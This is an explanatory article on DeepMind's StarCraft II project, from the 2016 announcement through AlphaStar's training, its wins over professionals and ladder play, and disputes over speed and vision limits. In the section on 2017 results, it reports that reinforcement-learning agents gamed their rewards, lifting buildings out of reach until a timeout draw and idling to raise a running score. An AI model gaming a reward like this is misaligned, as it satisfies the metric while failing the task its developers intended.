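# DeepMind's 2016 announcement of StarCraft II as its next AI challenge, and how the forecasts about it came out

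## What DeepMind and Blizzard announced in November 2016

StarCraft II is a strategy video game that Blizzard Entertainment, a Californian developer, released in 2010. Blizzard and DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, announced on 4 November 2016 that they would open the game to AI researchers. They made the announcement at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in Anaheim. DeepMind did not claim to have a program that could play the game well, and researchers, players and forum members started guessing how long it would take to build one. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, as Smithsonian Magazine later recounted.

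### How a game goes

Before a game, each player picks one of three races: the human-like Terrans, the Zerg, who fight in large swarms, or the Protoss, who field fewer units that each take more resources to build. Professionals normally specialise in one race.

In an ordinary one-against-one game, a Terran player starts with a small base and some workers, who mine minerals. The player spends the minerals on more workers, then on a supply depot, which raises the number of units the player may own, then on a barracks, which trains marines, the basic foot soldiers. The opponent does much the same elsewhere on the map. Players see only the ground near their own units and buildings, a rule they call the fog of war, so the Terran player sends a worker across the map to look. If it finds a second base going up and hardly any soldiers, the player can attack now, while the defence is thin, or build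 a second base too and fight later with a bigger army. If the early attack fails, the minerals spent on it are lost and the opponent's second base starts to bring in more minerals. A player wins by destroying all the other side's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour, according to Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) in *StarCraft II*, a paper that DeepMind and Blizzard wrote together.

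Players act simultaneously in real time instead of taking turns. Each player sees one part of the map in detail through a movable camera, while a small overview map shows the rest coarsely. Players call running the economy "macro". Micromanagement, or "micro", is the fine control of single units in combat, such as pulling a wounded soldier out of range before it dies, and it rewards speed and precision. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM), which counts both useful commands and redundant clicks. Vinyals and colleagues write that humans typically manage between 30 and 300 APM, and that professionals often spike above 500.

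Most people play on Blizzard's online ranking, the ladder, which uses a matchmaking rating (MMR) to pair opponents of similar strength. PCGamesInsider.biz's *DeepMind AI is beating most humans in StarCraft II* describes the top league, Grandmaster, as limited to the best 200 players in a region. MMR alone determines their order within the league, and under the rules in Blizzard's *Patch 3.4*, the weakest members drop out every day.

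### The announcement

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. During the match, InquilineKea (2016) asked the forum LessWrong, *After Go, what games should be next for DeepMind?*, and Fortune (2016) reported that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis found StarCraft a potentially interesting challenge. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, was blunter that month, calling StarCraft "our likely next target" in Business Insider's *Now that Google's artificial brain is conquering Go, this classic computer game*.

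At the BlizzCon opening ceremony, Blizzard's president, Mike Morhaime, recalled AlphaGo's win and brought on Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind research scientist, to announce DeepMind's next AI challenge, StarCraft II. According to the transcript on the fan site Blizzplanet, Vinyals told the crowd that he had once been among the top-ranked players in Spain and Europe at Brood War, the expansion of the original StarCraft. He had also worked on Overmind, a program that played Brood War, as a doctoral student at Berkeley.

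*Skynet meets the Swarm* (Huang, 2011) describes the day the StarCraft bot Overmind first beat Vinyals. Vinyals, playing Terran, moved his defenders slightly out of position for a few seconds. Overmind's mutalisks, fast flying Zerg units, went through the gap and wiped out his workers, and his economy never recovered. The win came after dozens of test matches. Overmind went on to win the first StarCraft competition for bots, in 2010.

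That one game is weak evidence of how strong the bots were. A year later Vinyals easily defeated Skynet, the 2011 champion bot, according to Buro and Churchill's *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (2012). Skynet opened strongly but could not adapt when Vinyals changed strategy mid-game. Bots of that generation ran mostly on hand-written rules. Vinyals told Groot in *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team* that even Overmind used learning only to control its mutalisks. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg's *DeepMind, Master of Go, Takes on Popular Video Game Starcraft* (2016) still described the existing bots as unable to defeat talented humans, which overlooks Vinyals's loss in Berkeley but is fair in general.

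Vinyals announced a set of tools. Blizzard would release an application programming interface (API), through which a program observes the game and gives it commands. Blizzard's *BlizzCon Recap* gave the first quarter of 2017 as the target for its release. The accompanying blog post, *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, 2016), described two versions of the API. One, for hand-written bots, would give direct control of individual units and access to the full game state. The other, for programs that learn, would supply simplified images. The companies also planned "curriculum" scenarios, which were practice tasks of rising difficulty.

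The training material was to include recorded human games, and Morhaime told fans that they could help by playing online. A program can use such recordings for imitation learning, in which it predicts and copies what the human did. It can also improve by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good outcomes such as winning, and it can practice through self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself. BlizzPro's notes on the next day's panel, *Deep Mind Presentation*, mention both the recordings and self-play.

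DeepMind and Blizzard announced a research platform and set no date for a match against a top human, which Vinyals mentioned only as a hope. He told the crowd that much work remained, then added that "maybe we'll even see an agent" play a show match against the BlizzCon champion, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google’s DeepMind to use ‘messy’ world of StarCraft for AI research* (2016). In the blog post, he wrote that DeepMind was "still a long way from being able to challenge a professional human player". Some coverage made a match sound closer. PCGamesN (2016) reported that DeepMind would try to defeat a human opponent "in the near future", but ended the same article with Vinyals's sentence about the long way to go.

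### Why the game is hard for a machine

Chess and Go players can see the whole board. Vinyals pointed out that StarCraft players have to send units to find out what the opponent is doing and then remember it for a long time, because the scouted base disappears from view when the scout leaves or dies. A program therefore needs memory and has to act on guesses.

It also needs to plan, because whether it built the right units in the first minutes may become clear only when the armies meet, thousands of steps later. A program that learns from wins and losses gets one result at the end of the game and must work out which of its thousands of actions led to it.

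StarCraft also has a very large number of possible actions, and large actions break down into small ones. Vinyals gave the example of expanding to a new location. A human thinks of it as one decision, but carrying it out means moving the camera, having the resources ready and making the right clicks in the right order, all while the opponent is acting. Dan Klein, the Berkeley professor who led the Overmind team, told Huang that chess requires looking far ahead, Go has lots of pieces and poker has uncertainty, while StarCraft combines all three and leaves very little time to compute.

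Morris (2016), in *Google and Blizzard Will Help Researchers Use Starcraft to Train Artificial Intelligence*, observed, however, that real-time play could favour computers because they have more raw processing power. A machine that issues thousands of perfect commands a minute might win fights through speed and precision despite planning badly.

### The conditions DeepMind set

Vinyals wrote in the blog post that extremely fast control "doesn't necessarily demonstrate intelligence", so agents (the learning programs) must play within the limits of human dexterity, measured in actions per minute (APM). MIT Technology Review reported that the interface would limit commands per minute to a human level. According to BlizzPro, the team said at the panel that the program would have to use the same controls as a human player, including selecting units before commanding them.

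The other condition was about what the program sees. Vinyals wrote that "ultimately agents will play directly from pixels", meaning from the picture on the screen, as a human does.

Both conditions were loose. None of these accounts gives a number for human APM or specifies whether the limit would apply to a player's average or to the short bursts that decide battles, and "ultimately" sets no deadline. How well AlphaStar met these conditions later became the main dispute about its victories.

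### What the tools showed in August 2017

Blizzard missed its target of the first quarter of 2017, and the tools came out on 9 August as the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE). According to Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, the release included Blizzard's API, a DeepMind toolkit called PySC2, a set of practice games, the joint paper, and 65,000 anonymised recordings of human games, a number due to pass half a million within weeks.

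Agents initially received "feature layers" instead of pixels. These were stacks of grids laid over the map, each grid showing one property, such as terrain height, unit type, health or visibility. One stack covered the part of the map in the camera's view, and a coarser one covered the whole map. The DeepMind team tried playing this way and found that a 64 by 64 grid was enough for a human to pick out and control small units.

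Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds count more than 300 basic commands, compared with about 10 in an Atari game, and roughly 100 million (10⁸) possible actions once the program also has to choose points on a screen of 84 by 84. Almost all of those actions come from one command, which selects a group of units by dragging a rectangle. The player chooses two corner points, and each can lie on any of 84 × 84 = 7,056 positions. That gives 7,056², or about 50 million, pairs, and a yes-or-no option to add to the current selection doubles this to about 100 million. Because a great many of those rectangles would select the same units or none, 10⁸ is a fair measure of how many outputs a learning program faces but overstates how many different things a player can usefully do.

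The agents acted once every 8 frames, where a frame is one step of the game's simulation. Vinyals and colleagues equate that with about 180 actions per minute, a reasonable pace for an intermediate player. At the game's fast speed of 22.4 frames a second, the rate is 168. The game also paused at each step until the agents finished computing, which gave them a large advantage over any human.

The release also included a "raw" interface with no camera. Fog of war still hid some units, but a program could see all the others at once, anywhere on the map, and command its own units directly. Vinyals and colleagues trained none of their agents on this interface and wrote that using it counts as "cheating" in comparisons with humans. They saw the real challenge as beating the best players from pixels and under strict time limits.

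Their own first results were nowhere near that. They trained neural networks with a standard reinforcement learning method called A3C, in which the network produces probabilities for its possible actions and also a forecast of the reward to come. When the actual reward beats the forecast, training makes the actions that led to it more likely, and when it falls short, less likely. The test bed was seven mini-games, each isolating a piece of the full game: walking a marine to a beacon, collecting mineral shards with two marines, hunting down hidden Zerg units, two kinds of battle, gathering resources, and building marines from scratch. A DeepMind game tester of novice level and a Grandmaster played them too. These are average scores on three of the seven, with the best of the trained networks in each case:

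| Mini-game | Best trained agent | Novice | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting mineral shards | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Defeating roaches (a battle) | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Building marines | 6 | 138 | 133 |

In the battle the agent more than doubled the novice's score. Building marines requires first building workers, supply depots and barracks, and the trained agents made little progress at it. The best of many randomly generated, untrained networks scored 8, higher than any agent the researchers had trained. They thought the marine-building mini-game was perhaps the closest of the seven to real StarCraft, so the blog post's remark that the agents "perform well on these mini-games" was generous.

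On the full game, the agents played against the easiest of the ten computer opponents that ship with StarCraft II. Both sides played Terran, and a game was declared a tie after 30 minutes. None of the agents won a game. When rewarded only for the final result, the most successful agent learned to lift its Terran buildings off the ground and keep them out of reach until time ran out. The researchers then rewarded the running score that Blizzard calculates from a player's resources, units and buildings. Most of those agents left their initial workers mining and built nothing else, which kept the score rising slowly.

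Trial and error stalled because an agent that never wins has no wins to reinforce, and random play does not produce a win in a game this long. Vinyals told Groot that untrained agents would move the camera away from their own base and fail to find the way back. When one did get back by luck, its next action might be to select all the workers and send them off somewhere. Vanian (2017), in *Google Wants to Teach a Computer to Be the World’s Best StarCraft*, called a win over the top players "likely years away".

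The more promising result in the joint paper came from recordings of human games. Vinyals and colleagues trained networks on 800,000 ladder games to predict each player's next action, and then let the trained network play. It built armies, and it produced more marines in the unrestricted full game than the reinforcement learning agents had in a mini-game designed only for building marines. They suggested starting from imitation and then improving the agent by reinforcement learning, with winning as the reward.

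## How AlphaStar learned to play and what it won

DeepMind followed the joint paper's plan and trained AlphaStar by imitation first, then by reinforcement learning. It built two generations of the program. The first beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018, and DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (24 January 2019) outlines its training. The second played on the public ladder in the summer of 2019, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, Nature, 2019) gives its full method.

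### From the game to a command

AlphaStar is a neural network. At each step it receives an overview map and a list of visible units, with attributes such as each unit's position and damage, rather than a picture of the game. It then chooses, in order, one of several hundred types of action (move, attack, build and so on), which of its units will carry it out, where, and how long to wait before it next observes the game. The wait averages 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds.

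AlphaStar chooses each part of a command based on the parts it has already chosen, so it never has to score every complete command separately. There are about 10²⁶ possible commands at each step, compared with 10⁸ in the 2017 tools. Much of that number comes from the choice of units, because AlphaStar can directly select any subset of them, and an army of 50 units has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, subsets.

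The network uses a transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) to relate each unit on the list to all the others. A memory component carries over information from earlier steps, which is necessary because of the fog of war, and a "pointer network" picks units from the list. Vinyals and colleagues added components one at a time and tested each version, trained only by imitation, against the game's built-in "elite" computer opponent. The transformer raised the win rate from 36% to 71%. Another component, which places the information about each unit at its position on the map, raised it to 87%. The finished network has 139 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but needs only 55 million of them during play. It ran on a single consumer graphics card.

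### Copying human players

The imitation stage used 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22% of the ladder. At each moment of a recording, the network assigned probabilities to the possible actions, and training shifted those probabilities toward the action the human took. Irpan (2019) noted in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that this stage took three days for the January version.

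The network also received a short summary of the human's strategy, which the researchers call *z*. It listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The researchers left *z* blank 10% of the time, so the network learned to play both with and without a given strategy. They then trained the network further on 16,000 winning games by players above 6,200 MMR, which raised its win rate against the elite opponent from 87% to 96% in games between two Protoss players.

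On the ladder, the imitation-only agents reached 3,947 MMR as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg. The average of 3,699 put them above 84% of human players. This was a large improvement on the 2017 agents, which never won a full game. The agents were rated near the bottom of the skill range of the players they had copied, even though they had extra training on games by much better players.

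### Learning from wins and losses

In the reinforcement learning stage, an agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. As in the 2017 experiments, part of the network forecast the result, and training compared the outcome with that forecast. The researchers improved the forecasts by giving that part of the network both players' view of the game, but only during training, because the forecast is not needed in a real match. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents whose forecasts used only their own side's view.

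A new update rule, UPGO, helps the agent learn from games in which it plays well and then blunders. If the agent learned only from the final result, a loss would count against the good moves too. UPGO uses the actual outcome as long as the agent's actions do at least as well as forecast. At the first action that does worse, it uses the forecast made at that point instead of what actually happened afterward. Adding UPGO raised the win rate against fixed opponents from 73% to 82%.

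Discovering new strategies was harder. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so it learns to go back to ground units. It would have to take thousands of correct steps in a row by chance to learn that aircraft can be effective.

Human games helped keep such strategies in use. Every agent started from the imitation network and was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from that network's. The main agents, which DeepMind meant to play against humans, also received a *z* from a random human game and sometimes a small reward for following it.

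The researchers measured how much this helped by running ablations, tests that add or remove one component and compare the results. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the "very easy" computer opponent scores 418 and the elite one scores 603.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
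| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary *z* as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent stayed well below the very easy opponent. When it started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Most of the gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training. These tests covered only Protoss against Protoss on one map and stopped after 10¹⁰ steps, a little over two days at the speed of the full system. They show that learning from scratch was very slow, but they don't prove it impossible.

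### Why self-play can go in circles

In plain self-play, an agent trains against the latest version of itself. DeepMind's second blog post titled *AlphaStar*, published on 30 October 2019, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain what can go wrong. If the current agent prefers rock, the next one learns paper. Training against paper produces scissors, and training against scissors brings back rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent doesn't improve overall.

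StarCraft II has many such circles. Among Protoss units, Immortals (heavy walkers) beat Stalkers, Stalkers shoot down Void Rays, and Void Rays destroy Immortals, which cannot hit flying units.

An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against an even mixture of all its earlier versions. Against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, no throw does better than another, so training no longer pushes the agent from one throw to the next. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching strategy. But the agent wastes many games on old versions that it beats almost every time, and DeepMind found that the method did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

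AlphaStar's version, prioritised fictitious self-play, gives more games to the opponents that cause trouble. If *x* is the agent's estimated probability of beating an opponent, that opponent gets the weight

(1 − *x*)^*p*

and its share of the games is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An opponent that the agent always beats gets no games. The exponent *p* can be any positive number, and a larger one concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues do not give the value they used. Their main text describes shares proportional to each opponent's win rate against the agent, which would mean *p* = 1, while DI-engine's *starcraft player*, code from an open-source rebuild of the league, uses a "squared" weighting.

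If *p* = 2 and the agent beats three opponents with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by 0.90 gives about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games.

Too many games against far stronger opponents would also teach an agent little, because it would lose nearly all of them. For agents that are struggling, the researchers therefore used the weight *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of about equal strength. The three rules share out the same agent's games as follows:

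| Probability of beating the opponent | Even mixture | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

### The league

An agent can only learn to beat strategies that some opponent plays. DeepMind therefore trained a population of agents, called the league, and gave some of them the sole job of finding weaknesses in others. DeepMind compares the agents that look for weaknesses to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to become the best player. The system also periodically froze a copy of each agent and kept it in the league as an opponent that no longer learned.

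Each race had one **main agent**, which never started over. It played 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against opponents that the weighting rule chose from all the frozen players. The remaining 15% were against earlier main agents that it could no longer beat and against frozen main exploiters.

Each race also had one **main exploiter**, which trained only against the main agents. Once it beat all three in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the system froze a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network so it could look for another weakness.

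Two **league exploiters** for each race looked for strategies that beat every player in the league. They trained against all the frozen players, and each had a one-in-four chance of being reset whenever the system saved a copy of it.

Suppose a main exploiter finds an early rush that beats each main agent three times out of four. A frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league. With *p* = 2, the copy gets a weight of 0.75² = 0.56, against 0.1² = 0.01 for an opponent the main agents beat nine times out of ten. The main agents therefore face the rush often until they learn to stop it, and often again if they forget how.

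The ablations support this design. The main agent's rating was 1,540 in a league of only main agents, 1,693 when main exploiters were added, and 1,824 when league exploiters were added too. The whole league's resistance to exploitation, measured separately, rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

Plain self-play did better in these tests than the rock-paper-scissors story suggests. It reached 1,519 by itself, compared with 1,540 for an even mix of self-play and the weighting rule, and 1,273 for the weighting rule alone. Self-play made agents strong quickly, but they forgot some of what they had learned unless they also played old opponents. Against whichever of its own past versions gave it the most trouble, an agent won an average of 46% of its games under self-play and 71% under the mix.

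In the full league, the main exploiters won less and less often as training went on, and the main agents improved against 17 human-style strategies that the researchers had kept out of the league. Vinyals and colleagues also counted groups of three agents in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. They found about three million that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone.

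Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPUs, chips built for neural networks, and played 16,000 games at once. The league produced almost 900 frozen players. The method may depend on that scale, because a reset exploiter has to catch up with a main agent that never stops training. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a smaller rebuild of the league, reports that giving the exploiters as many steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than 10 days per round. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training continued.

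### Ten wins and a loss

The January version came from an earlier, less standardised league. The league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and the most experienced agents played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft, or roughly 10 million ten-minute games. Each agent had its own goal, such as beating one particular rival or winning with more of a certain unit, and the goals changed during training. Early agents often used risky rushes, but later ones dropped them and built stronger economies. All of them played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map.

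According to the timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018. TLO normally plays Zerg but was using Protoss. After another week of training, AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0 on 19 December. DeepMind placed MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players.

DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when it presented them on a live stream. Stokel-Walker (2019) reported in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* that more than 55,000 people watched. MaNa also played and won one live game that day against a new prototype that had to use a camera and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa counts 11 different agents across the 11 games, so neither professional met the same opponent twice.

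In the same blog post, DeepMind rated the camera version of AlphaStar above 7,000 MMR on an internal leaderboard. An internal rating needs to be checked against ordinary opponents, and AlphaStar's games on the ladder provided that check.

### The European ladder

DeepMind changed the training before the ladder test. The new league used the fixed roles of main agents and exploiters, ran without manual adjustment, and started only from imitation networks. The January league had also drawn on agents from earlier experiments. Training lasted 44 days instead of 14, with twice as many chips per agent. A single network for each race now had to play opponents of all three races, with a camera view and tighter speed limits.

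In July 2019, Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* invited European players to opt in to games against AlphaStar. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the ladder's normal matchmaking, and the results counted towards players' matchmaking ratings as usual. AlphaStar did not learn from these games. Blizzard had changed the ladder's maps a few weeks earlier, so AlphaStar played only on the four of the seven current maps that it had already trained on.

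DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training, over 360 games in all. Agents trained only by imitation played 30 games per race. Agents with 27 days of league training played 60 per race and placed in the top 0.5% of players. DeepMind stopped that test while their ratings were still rising, because players had identified the accounts. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players recognized three accounts because they had all played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. The final agents, with 44 days of training, played 30 games per race, which DeepMind spread over several accounts.

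Vinyals and colleagues therefore calculated the final ratings with Blizzard's formula instead of taking them directly from the ladder. Under this formula, a player rated 300 points above an opponent should win about 70% of the time. As a check, they applied it to TLO's last 200 games and got 6,334, compared with his official average of 6,336.

| Race | Wins in 30 games | MMR | Players outranked | Players above, of about 90,000 |
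|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% | about 63 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% | about 126 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% | about 216 |

The last column follows from the percentages. The Terran and Zerg agents won equally often, but the Terran agent faced stronger opponents. Vinyals and colleagues summarise the result as Grandmaster level for all three races and above 99.8% of ranked players. This is comfortably true for Protoss and Terran. The Zerg agent was at the edge of the Grandmaster league, which has 200 places. Under Blizzard's formula, 30 games leave a standard error of roughly 140 points, so its true place could be on either side of the cutoff.

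Even the Protoss agent rated slightly below TLO, whom the January agents had beaten 5–0 under looser limits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous games against changing opponents did not test how AlphaStar would cope with someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses. Unlike DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaStar had not beaten the best player in the world, but Scientific American reported that DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete.

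## How far speed, vision and exploitable mistakes decided the matches

Players began arguing about the matches as soon as DeepMind released the replays in January 2019. In its blog post, DeepMind attributed the ten wins to better decisions, not to faster clicking, quicker reactions or a better view of the map. Many viewers thought AlphaStar had fought better than its two human opponents but had not made better decisions. When asked afterwards whether decisions or mechanics had won, MaNa leaned towards mechanics, the execution of commands, and said there had been few crucial decisions.

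### Why average speed misleads

DeepMind's evidence on speed was a graph of actions per minute, on which AlphaStar averaged 277, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. Five days later DeepMind clarified that TLO's rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective (non-redundant) actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

MaNa acted faster than AlphaStar in their second game, but AlphaStar's fastest burst of actions was more useful. Korzekwa, who studied the replays for the research group AI Impacts, measured an average of 180 actions per minute (APM) for AlphaStar and 270 for MaNa, with highest five-second peaks of 495 and 615. MaNa hit his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between two hotkeys, one for his workers and one for his main building, without giving either a new order. AlphaStar hit its peak near the end, in the battle that probably won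 it the game, when it was steering units into MaNa's base, concentrating fire on the most vulnerable defenders, lifting others off the ground with a special ability, and still giving a few orders at home.

Korzekwa also played the built-in computer opponent while making as many pointless clicks as he could. He averaged 130 APM, compared with 50 in an ordinary game that day, and played about equally well in both.

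DeepMind capped the December agents at 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods, down to 300 over a full minute. It took these values from human statistics, but a human's 50 actions in five seconds include repeated clicks and idle key presses. AlphaStar specified its units and targets directly, had no mouse to aim and could use nearly all 50 in a fight.

In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Oriol Vinyals said that the cutoff on the agents' actions per minute was "probably set a bit too high" and that some agents had combined high speed with precision. He thought a professional could realistically make 300 precise actions per minute, but probably not 800. He also said that the field had no agreed limit and that older bots made up to 40,000 actions per minute.

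Aleksi Pietikäinen, a critic whose argument Boing Boing summarised, suspected that DeepMind could not have set the cap lower. He thought AlphaStar had copied the human habit of redundant clicking, so a strict cap would have crippled it. In his account, DeepMind loosened the cap, and the agents then learned strategies that depended on superhuman bursts. Vinyals and colleagues later took an agent trained only by imitation, which should have had the habit worst, and played it against itself under various caps. The much tighter cap they used on the ladder did not hurt it, which counts against his idea that a strict cap would have crippled AlphaStar.

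### How fast a professional fights

To find out how fast humans play in battle, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays featuring them. He dropped files that no longer opened and games that duplicated a player, race pairing or map, which left 15. For each player, he recorded the three highest five-second peaks in speed and whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He then added two to four more five-second stretches of combat.

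The professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat, but mostly peaked between 200 and 350 during it. One won with a combat peak of 215. Some combat readings were higher, but they included redundant clicks or orders for new units. The Zerg champion Serral once kept up 600 APM for ten seconds, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key that turns larvae into soldiers. Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 APM of real combat commands.

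In each of its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar's speed in combat peaked at close to 500 actions per minute or higher. Korzekwa found 14 stretches of combat in which it averaged more than 400 for five seconds, and six in which it averaged more than 500 for more than five seconds, all without wasted clicks. He concluded that speed gave AlphaStar a large enough advantage to substantially affect the match.

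He acknowledged that Reddit users may have missed faster players, and that he judged by eye what counted as combat and is no expert at the game. He also acknowledged that his software automatically left out some kinds of action and seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the bins are five seconds long. The gap he found is wide enough that a fair amount of such error would not eliminate it. It is harder to conclude that speed won the games, because the replays show how fast AlphaStar played, not how fast it had to play.

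Speed of this kind is partly skill. A reader who commented on Korzekwa's article called the whole APM debate misguided. The reader argued that MaNa's idle tabbing proves his fingers can go faster than they do in battle, so working out the right move must be what slows him down. On this view, an agent that finds 40 good commands in five seconds is thinking faster. But pressing two keys in turn is much easier than clicking accurately on one Stalker in a crowd, and AlphaStar never had to do the clicking.

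DeepMind could also point to choices that had little to do with speed. AlphaStar built more workers than professionals usually did, and MaNa copied the habit in the live game. TLO said the agents had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of. In the December games, AlphaStar seems to have made good decisions and also controlled its units better than any human could. Nobody can say how many of the ten games it would have won without that advantage in control.

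### What AlphaStar could see

The agents that won those ten games used the raw interface, which showed them everything outside the fog of war at once. In 2017, DeepMind's own researchers had called using this interface "cheating" for comparisons with humans. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), on the players' site TL.net, compared it to playing with the view zoomed all the way out.

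A human player has to move the camera to get that information, which takes time. In the ladder recordings that Vinyals and colleagues collected for the 2017 paper, moving the camera was the most common action, at 43% of the total. The December agents didn't need to do this. They could also fight in several places at once, which Korzekwa thought they used to great effect against MaNa.

Invisible units were a smaller issue. An attentive human can notice one by a faint shimmer on the screen. AlphaStar received an explicit signal that something was there, but still needed a detector before it could attack. Vinyals said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw no way to simulate the shimmer that would satisfy everyone.

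DeepMind's first reply on vision was that the agents switched their attention between places about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO. This describes where the agents acted, though, and they still knew what was happening everywhere else. For its better reply, DeepMind trained two new agents against the existing league, one with the raw interface and one that had to move a camera and could see details only within its view. After seven days, the camera agent's internal rating was almost as high as the raw-interface agent's.

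Neither agent played from pixels, the eventual goal that Vinyals had named in 2016, so neither had to recognise anything in a picture.

### How MaNa beat the live agent

On 24 January, MaNa played the camera agent, which built a large force of Stalkers. MaNa loaded Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and took them to the agent's base. The agent's whole army turned round to deal with them. MaNa pulled the transport back out of sight, the army left, and he returned. A good human player would have kept a few units at home or built a Phoenix, a flying fighter that can shoot down a transport, but the agent did neither. Its army's movement back and forth gave MaNa time to build what *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1* calls "an overpowering army of Immortals", and he won the battle that followed.

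MaNa won by exploitation more than by ordinary good play, finding one mistake and getting the agent to repeat it. Korzekwa remarks that professionals don't win tournament matches that way.

Korzekwa considers three explanations: the agent couldn't handle controlling the camera, it had trained too little, or all the AlphaStar agents had flaws like this and MaNa had finally found one. He favours the first two. The live agent coped worse than the December agents with events on opposite sides of the map, and split its army less. It had also trained for about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the live agent, and they lost 94% of their league games against the agents that beat MaNa.

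DeepMind's ratings cast doubt on both of these explanations. They put the camera agent at over 7,000 MMR, about level with the agents that had beaten MaNa, despite the camera and the short training. If the rating was right, neither handicap explains much of the agent's loss. If it was wrong, DeepMind loses its best evidence that the raw view hardly mattered. A single game can't show whether the rating was right, since strong players lose single games too.

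The agents may have shared this flaw because the league may never have produced the tactic for them to learn from. Korzekwa could not tell whether any of them had ever harassed a base the way MaNa did. Players later reported similar blunders by AlphaStar on the ladder, which makes a shared flaw more plausible than Korzekwa allowed. However, MaNa never got to try the tactic on the December agents.

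### Race, map and a new opponent every game

TLO's defeat is weak evidence of how AlphaStar compared with professionals, because he played Protoss instead of his usual Zerg. DeepMind described him as a Grandmaster-level Protoss player, which is well below his professional standard. Vinyals said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that MaNa was about 1,000 MMR stronger than TLO with Protoss and would beat him about 99% of the time, though Blizzard's rating formula gives 96%. Even so, Vinyals had expected AlphaStar to lose to TLO 5–0. The same objection doesn't apply to the MaNa series, because MaNa specialises in Protoss.

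In January, DeepMind said that keeping to one map and one pairing of races saved training time and reduced the variance in its internal results, and that the same method would work for the other races. It had yet to demonstrate this last claim, but did so later that year with its ladder agents.

The change of agent from game to game is a more awkward point. DeepMind drew the agents "without replacement" from the mixture at the league's Nash equilibrium, so no agent could come up twice. It regarded them as parts of a single player, and a professional also varies his strategy during a series. But a human who varies his strategy keeps the same bad habits, and his opponent can use in game four what he learned in game one. MaNa could do that only if the agents had habits in common.

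### What the ladder rules changed

For the ladder games, DeepMind drew up new conditions with professional players and Blizzard staff.

| Condition | December 2018 | Ladder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Every visible unit in full detail | Full detail only within the camera view |
| Cap over five seconds | 50 actions | 22 actions |
| Races played | Protoss | All three |
| Maps | 1 | 4 |

According to DeepMind, one agent action combines selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game may count as three actions. The cap of 22 agent actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute, could therefore appear in the game as up to 792 actions per minute (APM). However, camera moves also count toward the cap, and the game doesn't include them in APM.

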